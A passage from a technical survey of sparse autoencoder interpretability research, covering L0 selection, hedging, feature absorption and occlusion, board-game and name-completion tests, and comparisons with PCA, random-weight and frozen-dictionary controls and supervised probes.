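| 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.117 | 0.206 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.012 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.059 | 0 |

With an average of 0.6 active latents per input, the SAE has too few to give every feature present its own latent. The true dictionary then misses a quarter of the features present, however it spreads its latents across the inputs, while a single latent from the pair turned towards each other captures most of both features when they occur together. With 0.8, only the true directions reconstruct everything. With 1.2, the pair turned apart also reconstructs everything, using two latents even for an input with one feature, so the true directions no longer have a lower reconstruction error.

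Here, the latents would mix even if the features were independent. In *Sparse but Wrong*, the constants can absorb each feature's average, and the mixing depends on the correlations instead. In one experiment, five features each fired 40% of the time, so two were present on average, and one was positively correlated with the other four. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for those four each contained some of the fifth, even though training started from the true dictionary. When the correlations were negative, they contained a negative amount of it.

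A larger experiment had 50 correlated features, 11 of them present on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered all the features. With an L0 of 5, its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary held to the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it and better training would not help.

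This makes a common comparison of SAEs misleading. Researchers usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the variant with the lower error at each L0. In the experiment with 50 features, a method that returned the true dictionary would have the higher error at every L0 below 11.

Setting L0 too high is less harmful than setting it too low, which affected every latent. Too high an L0 also produced mixed latents, but many of the others were still correct. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE ended up with the correct features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

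### How to find the right L0

A researcher who doesn't know the true features can't count how many are present, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing L0 from the dictionary instead. They average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latent directions and choose the L0 at which this average is lowest. Mixing puts parts of the same features into several latents, which raises the absolute similarity between their directions. In the two-feature example, the absolute similarity is 0 for the true directions, 0.71 for the pair turned towards each other, and 0.34 for the pair turned apart. In the experiment with 50 features, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

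Those features were perpendicular, which favours the method. A language model's features can't all be perpendicular, and related features may have similar directions for good reasons, so the lowest average may not occur at the right L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that on Gemma 2 2B, the L0 the method selects matches the one at which individual latents best predict labelled concepts. They also conclude that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low. The agreement between two quite different measures is encouraging, but it comes from one model.

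The right L0 also depends on the SAE's width. Each SynthSAEBench activation contains 34 features on average, but an SAE with 4,096 latents can't represent all the features in the benchmark, and an L0 of 25 suited most variants of that size. In a narrow SAE, hedging may leave some features mixed at every L0. Given the results on starting too high or too low, it seems safer to begin with a high L0 and reduce it.

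### Metrics, architectures or the loss

The researchers who ran these experiments disagree about what the results show. Korznikov and colleagues stress that they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. As support, they show that SAEs with partly frozen random weights score almost as well on language models as fully trained ones. Their evidence against explained variance is convincing, since it was about 0.67 when recovery was almost zero. But a better metric would only reveal the SAEs' failure to recover the features.

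Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the failures in SynthSAEBench to the SAE architectures and their training. They rightly reason that a wrong theory of how networks represent things can't be the cause, because the features in their data are directions. But an SAE's architecture has several parts, and the encoder's form doesn't seem to be the main problem, because the probes did well and the more flexible matching pursuit did badly. An experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues (2026) also suggests that the difficulty lies in learning the dictionary. Keeping an SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with an iterative search did not close the gap in recovery.

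Hedging and the effect of a low L0 suggest that the loss can favor the wrong features. If a dictionary that mixes features has a lower reconstruction error than the true one, successful training leads the SAE to the mixed dictionary. This explains well why SAEs that are too narrow or too sparse learn the wrong features, and most SAEs for language models are probably among them. It doesn't explain the results with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, where the width and L0 were right, the features were independent, and one version had equal firing rates. The remaining possible causes are the one-step encoder and the training process. Telling them apart would require measuring how well the true dictionary reconstructs the activations with the best encoder of the same form, which Korznikov and colleagues do not report.

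A further explanation for the long-tailed version is that training corrects a latent's direction only on inputs where the latent is active (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026, *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*). With plain gradient descent, the average correction for a feature is therefore proportional to its firing rate. The most frequent feature in the long-tailed data is about 20,000 times as common as the rarest, so the rarest would take about 20,000 times as long to learn, even if the SAE always activated the right latents. Adam, the usual training method, reduces this disadvantage but does not remove it.

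Their remedy, BeFOND, rescales the corrections to compensate for rarity. It also replaces the encoder with repeated steps in which latents with overlapping directions suppress each other. Vafaii and colleagues tested it on SynthSAEBench with 16,384 latents, one for every feature, and it beat the SAEs they compared it with, including on the rarest quarter of features. This supports the view that slow learning is part of the problem and better training can fix some of it.

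The evidence has limits. BeFOND changes both the learning and how it finds the active latents, and Vafaii and colleagues found that both changes matter. The guarantee that rare features learn as fast as common ones assumes that the latents' activity is already known and fixed. David Chanin, a co-author, also created the benchmark, so a test by another group would be useful. Because this SAE had a latent for every feature, its success is little evidence of how BeFOND would perform with narrow dictionaries, where the loss itself favours mixing.

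## Board games, names and spelling: networks whose variables can be checked

Unlike artificial activations, those in a trained network feed into later layers, but researchers seldom know which features to look for. In 2024, three research teams chose tasks in which they could work out some of the network's variables from the input, without an SAE: the position on a game board, the names in a sentence and the first letter of a word. The networks were small and most of the SAEs were early designs, so the scores reflect the methods of that year.

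### Boards that the network never sees

In Othello, players capture the opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own, and captured discs change colour, so a single move can alter squares filled long before. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied one network trained on 20 million randomly generated Othello games and another trained on 16 million human chess games. Both are transformers with eight layers and 512-dimensional activations, trained to predict the next token in a game's list of moves. They were never shown a board or given the rules, but replaying the moves gives an exact label for every square.

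Tracking the board helps the networks predict moves, because the legal moves depend on it. The chess network predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. Kenneth Li and colleagues had already read the board from the Othello network's activations with a nonlinear probe. Neel Nanda then showed that a linear probe is enough and that one can also edit the board the network represents. The networks represent the board relative to the player about to move, so a latent for "my knight on f3" matches the label "white knight on f3" only on White's turns. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used only activations from just before White's moves.

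They trained over 500 SAEs on each network, using the activations after the sixth layer, and checked them against properties such as "there is a knight on f3". There are 768 of these in chess (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece) and 128 in Othello. Two scores measure the match:

- Coverage takes the single latent that detects a property best and records its F1, then averages over all the properties. A latent counts as on when its strength exceeds some fraction of its maximum.
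- Board reconstruction uses all the latents together. From 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues noted which properties hold at least 95% of the time when a given latent is on. In 1,000 other games they predicted a piece on a square whenever a latent with that property was on, and computed the F1 of each predicted board.

| Best score | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
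|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low scores for random weights show that the SAEs' success depends on structure that the networks learned. The gap between the two scores suggests that the SAEs found latents that are precise but fire on only some of the positions with a given property. Suppose ten latents each fire on a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3, and never otherwise. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so the best F1 is only 0.18, yet reconstruction is perfect because one of the ten always fires when the knight is there.

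The sparsity objective encourages latents for common configurations of pieces. A chess position has up to 32 pieces, so a dictionary with one latent per piece and square would need up to 32 active latents for the board alone. A single latent for a castled king, its rook and three pawns replaces five of them. Karvonen and colleagues designed the reconstruction score with such configuration latents in mind, but they don't report how many of their latents are of this kind.

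Coverage is also hard to judge without a baseline. Halfway through an Othello game, each colour holds about a quarter of the squares. A latent that was always on would have an F1 of 0.4 for a property that is true a quarter of the time, so an average F1 of 0.52 is less impressive for Othello than it would be for rare features.

Linear probes outperformed the SAEs, and Karvonen and colleagues conclude from this that SAEs miss some of the information in the activations. That is likely, but part of the gap may come from the reconstruction rule, which ignores every latent below 95% precision and every combination of latents. They warn that another rule could give different results. The probes were also trained with labels for every property, whereas the SAEs needed labels only after training, to work out what each latent meant.

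The scores revealed differences that the usual measures missed. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on L0 and on how well the network predicted moves from the reconstructions, but the wider ones matched the board better. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a new penalty, which raises each latent's strength to a power p and sums the results. With p = 1 this is the L1 penalty, and a strength of 10 is penalized ten times as much as a strength of 1. With p = 0.2 it is penalized only 1.6 times as much, so the penalty comes close to counting active latents. Training with a low p from the start tended to get stuck, so they lowered p gradually from 1 to 0.2. This raised coverage to about the level of Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strong it is, and need 50% more computation.

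Later work has not changed the scores much. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares Matryoshka SAEs with four other types on the chess network and reports similar peak scores for all of them. Matryoshka SAEs did worse above an L0 of about 150, perhaps because 150 active latents are a lot for a 512-dimensional space. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (Du, Hong and Imran, 2025) cites a 2024 report by Robert Aizi that SAEs found only 9 of 180 board-state features in the Othello network. A stricter standard for a match probably explains much of the difference from Karvonen and colleagues' scores.

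Nanda's edits are evidence that the Othello network uses its representation of the board. Coverage and reconstruction measure only how well the SAE's latents detect the state of the board, so they don't test whether the network uses those latents. A dictionary whose latents each represent an arrangement of several squares could reconstruct nearly every board even if later layers use each square's state separately.

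### Completing a sentence with the right name

A language model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, does this. They traced the computation to 26 attention heads, components that copy information from one token's position to another. A head computes a query at the receiving position and a key at each source position, and copies most from the positions whose keys match the query. Some of the 26 heads detect which name occurs twice. Others pass on a signal that steers attention away from that name, and the last group, called name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

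This account identifies three variables that the model should need: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John) and the order in which the two names first appear. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used them to build a dictionary with labels, as a standard for SAEs to meet. The vector for "the indirect object is Mary" is

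u(Mary) = average activation when the indirect object is Mary − average activation

They used 20,000 sentences to compute such a vector for every value of each variable at every relevant point in the 26 heads. Each activation is then approximately the overall average plus three vectors, one per variable. The method works because the variables are independent, so the subject and the order average out of u(Mary). If Mary tended to occur with certain other names, u(Mary) would contain part of their vectors. For such cases Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the vectors jointly by regression, as the follow-up *SAGE* (2024) does.

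The choice of variables matters too. Describing the sentence by its first, second and third names, which seems just as natural, gave vectors that approximated the model's behaviour poorly. This makes it more credible that GPT-2 Small uses variables close to the indirect object, the subject and their order.

### Supervised dictionaries against SAEs

Makelov and colleagues trained two kinds of SAE with an L1 penalty at each point in the circuit. They trained task SAEs only on sentences of this form and general SAEs on ordinary web text. They compared both with the supervised dictionary in three ways.

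To test approximation, they replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured how much more strongly the model still favoured Mary over John. They also removed the reconstruction, leaving only the average plus the reconstruction error. If the dictionary captures everything relevant, this should damage the model as much as replacing its activations with the average. The supervised dictionary did well on both tests. The task SAEs were clearly worse but still usable, and the general SAEs did worst.

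For control, they tried to change one variable, for example from Mary to another name. The supervised edit subtracts one vector and adds another:

x′ = x − u(old name) + u(new name)

The benchmark for the supervised edit is activation patching, which inserts the whole activation from a sentence with the new name. The edit led to the same prediction as patching more than 80% of the time in every part of the circuit. This excludes edits to the subject's name, where leaving the activation unedited often gave the same prediction as patching.

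For the SAEs, a search chose up to k latents to remove or add to bring the activation as close as possible to the one from the other sentence. It could choose different latents for each sentence, and they didn't have to correspond to any variable a person would name. Editing the task SAEs' latents could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object, but it took more changes than with the supervised dictionary. The general SAEs often needed 32 or more changes for a noticeable effect. On web text, most of them had between 2 and 12 active latents per input, so an edit of that size comes close to replacing the whole reconstruction. The general SAEs did no better than task SAEs whose dictionaries Makelov and colleagues had frozen at random directions.

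To measure interpretability, they computed the F1 of each latent for particular names, for the order, and for combinations of these. Both kinds of SAE had many clearly interpretable latents, consistent with what Wang and colleagues had found about each head. In the task SAEs, keeping only the latents with an F1 of at least 0.6 preserved much of the model's performance, and removing those latents destroyed much of it.

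The general SAEs therefore had latents that detect names well but give almost no efficient control over the names. A researcher who looked only at what activates the latents would probably have considered these SAEs a success. The search for edits does not depend on any interpretation of the latents, so a mismatch between human concepts and the model's cannot easily explain the failure. Poor training might, since Makelov and colleagues did not tune the SAEs exhaustively. They also tested only one task on one model.

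They also found that the order of the names, which has only two values, often took up ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small subset of sentences with nothing obvious in common. In a simplified model with two Gaussian clouds of activations, they showed that an SAE with many randomly placed latents can have a lower loss than one with a single latent per cloud, whatever the weight of the L1 penalty. A variable with two equally common values is dense, so here too the sparsity objective doesn't favour the natural description.

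### A slightly stronger variable hides a weaker one

The clearest failure was in the queries of one name mover head in layer 10. These queries contain both the indirect object and the subject, and the model uses both, since removing either changes its preference for Mary over John by about 0.5, compared with an average preference of about 3.3. Across a wide range of dictionary sizes and penalty weights, the task SAEs had latents for many individual indirect objects but almost none for subjects. Makelov and colleagues call this failure feature occlusion.

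They noticed that the supervised vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects, and tested whether this was the cause. They subtracted increasing fractions of the indirect-object vectors from the activations and trained new SAEs on the results. As they subtracted more, more subject names had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5. An artificial dataset of random directions with the same lengths produced a similar pattern.

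A short calculation shows how a small difference in strength can matter so much. Suppose a feature has strength s when present and overlaps with no other feature. With an L1 penalty of weight λ, the best strength for its latent is s − λ/2, and having the latent lowers the loss on each input with the feature by

(s − λ/2)²

For λ = 1.6, this is 0.16 when s is 1.2 and 0.04 when s is 1. The stronger feature has 1.44 times the variance of the weaker one, but the SAE gains four times as much from learning it. The ratio of the gains shrinks towards 1.44 as λ falls, so the calculation doesn't explain why occlusion persisted over a wide range of penalties. Overlap probably contributes, because the queries have only 64 dimensions and must hold vectors for about 200 name and role combinations.

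This is the problem that Lampinen and colleagues warned about, occurring in a trained language model. Sparsity doesn't help, because a given name appears as the subject about as often as it appears as the indirect object. With equal firing rates, the variables differ in variance only because one is represented more strongly, and the SAE favors that one, as PCA would. The SAE's loss doesn't depend on whether the model uses the subject's name.

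The experiment predates TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and it seems nobody has published a rerun with them. A hard limit on active latents would remove the λ/2 term but leave a gain of s², so the order of preference would stay the same.

### How a word takes over its first letter

Language models aren't given the letters inside a token, but they can often spell it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma 2 2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and asked for the first letter of another word. The right answer is known for any word, and a linear probe on the word's activation shows whether the letter can be decoded there. They compared the probes with SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection.

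For each letter, one or a few latents pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe, but no SAE matched the probes' F1. A higher L0 raised recall but lowered precision, as on SynthSAEBench.

One latent in an SAE on the third layer seemed to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S, but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Instead, a latent that responds to forms of "short" fired. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly. It therefore contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent normally would.

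Ablating the "short" latent damaged the model's spelling of the word far more than ablating any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the latent's component along the probe's direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect. The latent's cosine similarity with the probe is 0.12, so the component that the model uses for spelling accounts for only about 1.4% of the latent's squared length and of its variance. They call the phenomenon feature absorption.

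### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for the rest of what the model represents about "short". Both have length 1 and are perpendicular. The activation is p for other words with S and p + c for "short". Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs with a parameter δ between 0 and 1:

| | Direction | Strength on other S-words | Strength on "short" |
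|---|---|---|---|
| General latent | p | 1 | 1 − δ |
| Specific latent | c + δp | 0 | 1 |

The reconstruction of "short" is (1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c, which is exact for every δ. If "short" makes up a share q of the inputs and other S-words a share r, the average sum of strengths is

q(2 − δ) + r

The sum falls steadily as δ rises, so the L1 penalty is lowest at δ = 1. At that value, the general latent is off whenever the word is "short", which also reduces the number of active latents for that word from two to one. With q = 0.05 and r = 0.20, the average sum is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with it.

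In this proof, the specific latent's direction grows longer as δ rises, but SAEs with an L1 penalty usually keep all directions at length 1. With that restriction, the strength on "short" becomes √(1 + δ²) and the average sum at δ = 1 is 0.27. The sum falls by less than in the proof, but it still falls whenever δ increases.

In the earlier example of sport and tennis, moving part of the general direction into the specific latent left the number of active latents the same. Here, the strengths have a fixed ratio, so the general latent can switch off completely and sparsity favours the wrong solution.

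Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one could occur only together with another, it learned the absorbed solution for that pair and correct latents for the remaining two. With some variation in the general feature's strength, absorption became partial:

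| General feature | Specific feature | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These numbers fit δ ≈ 0.78 with directions of length 1. The specific latent supplies a fixed amount of the general feature, and the general latent adds the rest. Some absorption remained when the specific feature occurred on its own 5% of the time.

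Absorption leaves the reconstruction unchanged and lowers L0, so it makes an SAE look better on both of the usual measures.

### How often it happens and what reduces it

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in Gemma Scope by finding words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents for the letter were off. For these words, they estimated the effect of ablating each active latent. They counted a case as absorption if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeded the next largest by a wide margin. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

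Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and the L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. Wider dictionaries have room for more word-specific latents, and a lower L0 increases the benefit of switching the general latent off. Widening an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption.

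The true rate is probably higher, because the measure misses partial absorption and cases in which several latents share the letter. The measure also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it gives its answer, so ablating latents at the word has little effect.

Splitting a letter among latents can be harmless. One SAE had a latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Together they cover the letter, and a researcher can easily find both. Absorption is worse because the exceptions look arbitrary. Someone who ablated the "starts with S" latent to remove the model's knowledge of which words start with S would leave that knowledge intact for "short", and a monitor based on the latent would miss the word.

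Among these tests, the absorption experiment gives the best evidence about what the model uses, because it identifies which part of a latent the model relies on. This evidence applies only to prompts that ask for spelling. The letter may be equally decodable from "short" in an ordinary sentence, where the model may not use it.

Matryoshka SAEs were the most promising remedy for absorption by 2025, because their smallest dictionary would reconstruct "short" badly if the general latent switched off. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) reports that Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B had substantially less absorption than other types in SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, but that redundant and unstable latents remain. The nested dictionaries also increase hedging, and Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on the chess tests, so less absorption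 doesn't mean better recovery in general.

Martin-Linares and Ling then tried to keep only the latents that matter to the model. After each round of training, they estimated how strongly each latent in the smallest dictionary affected the model's next-token prediction, kept those that accounted for 90% of the total effect, and trained a new SAE around them. After seven rounds, 197 latents from a dictionary of about 65,000 had survived both of the last two selections. SAEs built around these latents improved on several SAEBench measures. The method selects latents by their effect on predictions, but only from those an SAE has already learned by reconstruction. It would therefore miss a variable that the SAE did not learn at all, like the subject's name in GPT-2 Small.

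## Language models: sparse autoencoders against PCA, random dictionaries and supervised probes

Researchers could list the variables a model needs for board games, names and spelling, but nobody can do this for most of what a language model does with ordinary text. Researchers therefore compare SAEs with simpler methods, such as PCA, an SAE with some of its parts fixed at random values, or a classifier trained on labelled examples. SAEs did better than PCA, scored only slightly above the partly random SAEs on several measures, and mostly did worse than the classifiers.

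### Easier to describe than principal components

The comparison with PCA dates from 2023. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. They wanted to know how well a short description could predict when a latent fires. With thousands of latents to judge, they automated the work, using a method that researchers at OpenAI had developed for neurons:

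1. Record the latent's strength on every token in 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest strengths and ask it what the latent responds to.
3. Give that description to GPT-3.5 and ask it to guess the latent's strength on each token of ten other fragments, five with high strengths and five chosen at random.
4. Compute the correlation between the guessed and the actual strengths, which is the latent's score.

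A score of 1 would mean that the description predicts the strengths perfectly, but most scores were far lower. Among the first five latents in one layer, scores ranged from −0.11, for the description "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for a description that named the number 5 and, more weakly, personal names.

Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 each of SAE latents, PCA directions, ICA directions, single neurons and random directions. The SAE latents scored far higher than the rest in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth. ICA did about as well in the second-to-last layer, and the SAE was barely ahead in the last. This may be because late latents are best described by their effect on the output, which the scoring method doesn't measure. One last-layer latent, for example, raised the probability of a closing parenthesis.

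An SAE latent is inactive on most tokens, while a principal component is active on all of them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ran versions of PCA and ICA that allowed only as many active directions per token as the SAE had. This closed only a small part of the gap. The number of directions doesn't explain the gap either, since SAEs with fewer latents than the activations have dimensions scored about as well as wider ones.

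Cunningham and colleagues also checked which statistics of a latent's strengths correlate with its score. The correlation with variance was 0.02, so variance gave almost no information about whether a latent was easy to describe. The correlation with skew was 0.20, and with kurtosis it was 0.15 in the paper's table and 0.24 in its text. They explain the link with skew and kurtosis by the reasoning behind ICA, that interference from many other features should look roughly Gaussian. That would also explain why ICA was the best of the four alternatives. The effect is small, however, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in scores.

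A latent can be easy to describe without the model using it. The name-completion test by Cunningham and colleagues, which replaced latents' strengths with those from a sentence about Vanessa, is better evidence of use. An automated search ordered the latents so that each further replacement usually brought the model's predictions closer to those for the Vanessa sentence, and it ordered the principal components in the same way. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, the SAE latents needed fewer replacements than the principal components, and a smaller total change to the activations, to get equally close. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible.

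The SAEs also lost information. The sparser ones could not bring the predictions as close as the others could, however many latents the search replaced. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the reconstruction, the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it chooses among) rose from 25 to 40.

PCA is also a weak baseline. The editing test left out ICA, the strongest alternative in the interpretability test, and included no supervised method. Makelov and colleagues later tested a supervised dictionary on GPT-2 Small, and it gave far better control over the names than SAEs trained on ordinary text. The two tests used different models and SAEs, but both results are consistent with SAEs isolating the relevant information better than PCA does and much less well than a dictionary built from the right variables.

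### Transformers that have learned nothing

If interpretability scores measure what a network has learned, they should collapse when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three untrained versions:

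- the published starting weights, from before any training
- weights drawn at random, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, except that the tables converting tokens to vectors and back kept their trained values

They trained TopK SAEs with 64 latents per dimension on all of these, and scored 100 latents from each SAE with a test that takes less compute. A language model read a latent's description and some text with highlighted tokens, then judged whether the latent activated on those tokens.

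In the larger models, the latents from untrained networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. In the smallest models, the trained networks scored higher, which agrees with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues on single-layer transformers. Explained variance was also often similar between trained and untrained networks. The test did not score everything highly, though. In a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

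That control suggests that untrained networks still carry information about which token they were given. Even with random weights, each token enters the network as a fixed vector, which the residual stream carries from layer to layer. An SAE can then learn a latent that fires only on "Tuesday", and the description "the word Tuesday" will score very well. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the untrained networks, latents tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained networks the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things.

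SAE width may also help explain why the gap closed in larger models. With 64 latents per dimension, the largest model's SAE has about 262,000 latents, or about five for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The smallest model's SAE has about 33,000, fewer than one per token.

Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE on an untrained network may be describing it correctly. The activations do contain the identity of the current token, but no learned computation uses it, so a high score can't show that a latent matches a feature the network uses. In the chess experiments of Karvonen and colleagues, by contrast, scores were far lower for random weights than for trained ones. Their score required latents to match the board position, which a network must work out from the moves, whereas the identity of a token is given in the input.

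### Dictionaries frozen at random values

Korznikov and colleagues applied the same idea to the SAE itself. Besides its experiments on artificial activations, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, in which part of each SAE stays at or near its random starting values:

- **Frozen decoder.** The dictionary is a set of random directions that never change, and only the encoder and the constants learn.
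- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder.** The direction that each latent reads is random, and only its threshold and its dictionary direction learn.

The second variant came from observing that an SAE trained in the ordinary way had reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of the training steps, compared with 0.86 at the end. Most of its directions were still close to where they started at that point.

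Korznikov and colleagues used three tests besides reconstruction. In the interpretability test, one language model described a latent and another used the description to sort 100 passages into those that activate the latent and those that don't, so guessing would score 0.5. In sparse probing, they picked the one latent whose average strength differed most between examples with and without a concept, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured how well it classified new examples. Guessing would also score about 0.5. In causal editing, they replaced some of the latents' strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language spoken in Paris. The score averages success on the changed fact and on the facts that should stay the same.

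In the paper's main comparison, the frozen variants score 0.87 on interpretability and ordinary SAEs score 0.90. The corresponding scores are 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
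|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one. No single frozen variant matched the trained SAE on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and frozen SAEs 30 times per measure, across both models and three layers. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, in 21 for probing with one latent and in 20 for editing. The frozen variants came surprisingly close, but it is too strong to say they matched the trained SAE in most of these comparisons.

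The editing scores should also be measured from about 0.5, because an edit that changed nothing would get that score by failing on the fact it should change and succeeding on all the others. On layer 12 of Gemma, where the fully trained SAE clearly could edit, the frozen decoder kept only about a quarter of the margin above 0.5. On the other two layers, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a frozen SAE that comes close to them there has almost no editing ability.

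### How random is the soft-frozen dictionary?

The SAE with the soft-frozen decoder edited as well as the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within the allowed distance of any of the 73,728 starting directions. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE must work by combining nearly random directions.

The calculation rules out a close match with the feature, but it leaves room for a partial one. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and f the direction of a feature perpendicular to it. The direction

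0.8r + 0.6f

has length 1 and a cosine similarity of exactly 0.8 with r, so the rule permits it. Its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a great deal about a feature. In the spelling experiment, a latent whose similarity with the first-letter direction was only 0.12 supplied the letter that Gemma used.

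Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The second column below gives the largest similarity a latent could still reach with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction.

| Required similarity to the random start | Largest possible similarity to the feature | Explained variance | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
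| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Editing got worse as the decoder directions were allowed to change less during training, and it dropped sharply when they were frozen. This suggests that the learned part of the directions matters for editing, but that a fairly small learned part is enough. The fully frozen decoder is a better model of an SAE that has learned no directions than a decoder that can still learn a little.

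Even the frozen-decoder SAE uses some information about the model's activations. In the first table, its decoder directions are drawn at random from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so they point more often where the activations vary most. PCA uses the same information. When the directions were drawn uniformly instead, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43. The encoder is also trained normally, and sparse probing uses only the encoder's output. Another reason for the high probing scores, according to Korznikov and colleagues, is that among tens of thousands of latents some will track a given concept by chance.

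The results count more directly against the metrics than against the latents. If an SAE would score about 0.7 on probing whether or not its directions match the model's features, that score is very weak evidence either way. Trained SAEs could have found many of the right features and still score only slightly higher than the frozen ones, because both can do what the test measures. Korznikov and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who proposes a new type of SAE also train the frozen versions and report the difference on each measure.

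### Supervised probes on 113 tasks

Another way to judge SAEs is by whether they help with a task that other methods can already do. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline made the front page, whether a tweet is happy or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and trained classifiers on the activation at the last token.

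The baselines, trained directly on the activation, included logistic regression, logistic regression on the top principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on latents that Gemma Scope SAEs computed from the activation. Each probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example.

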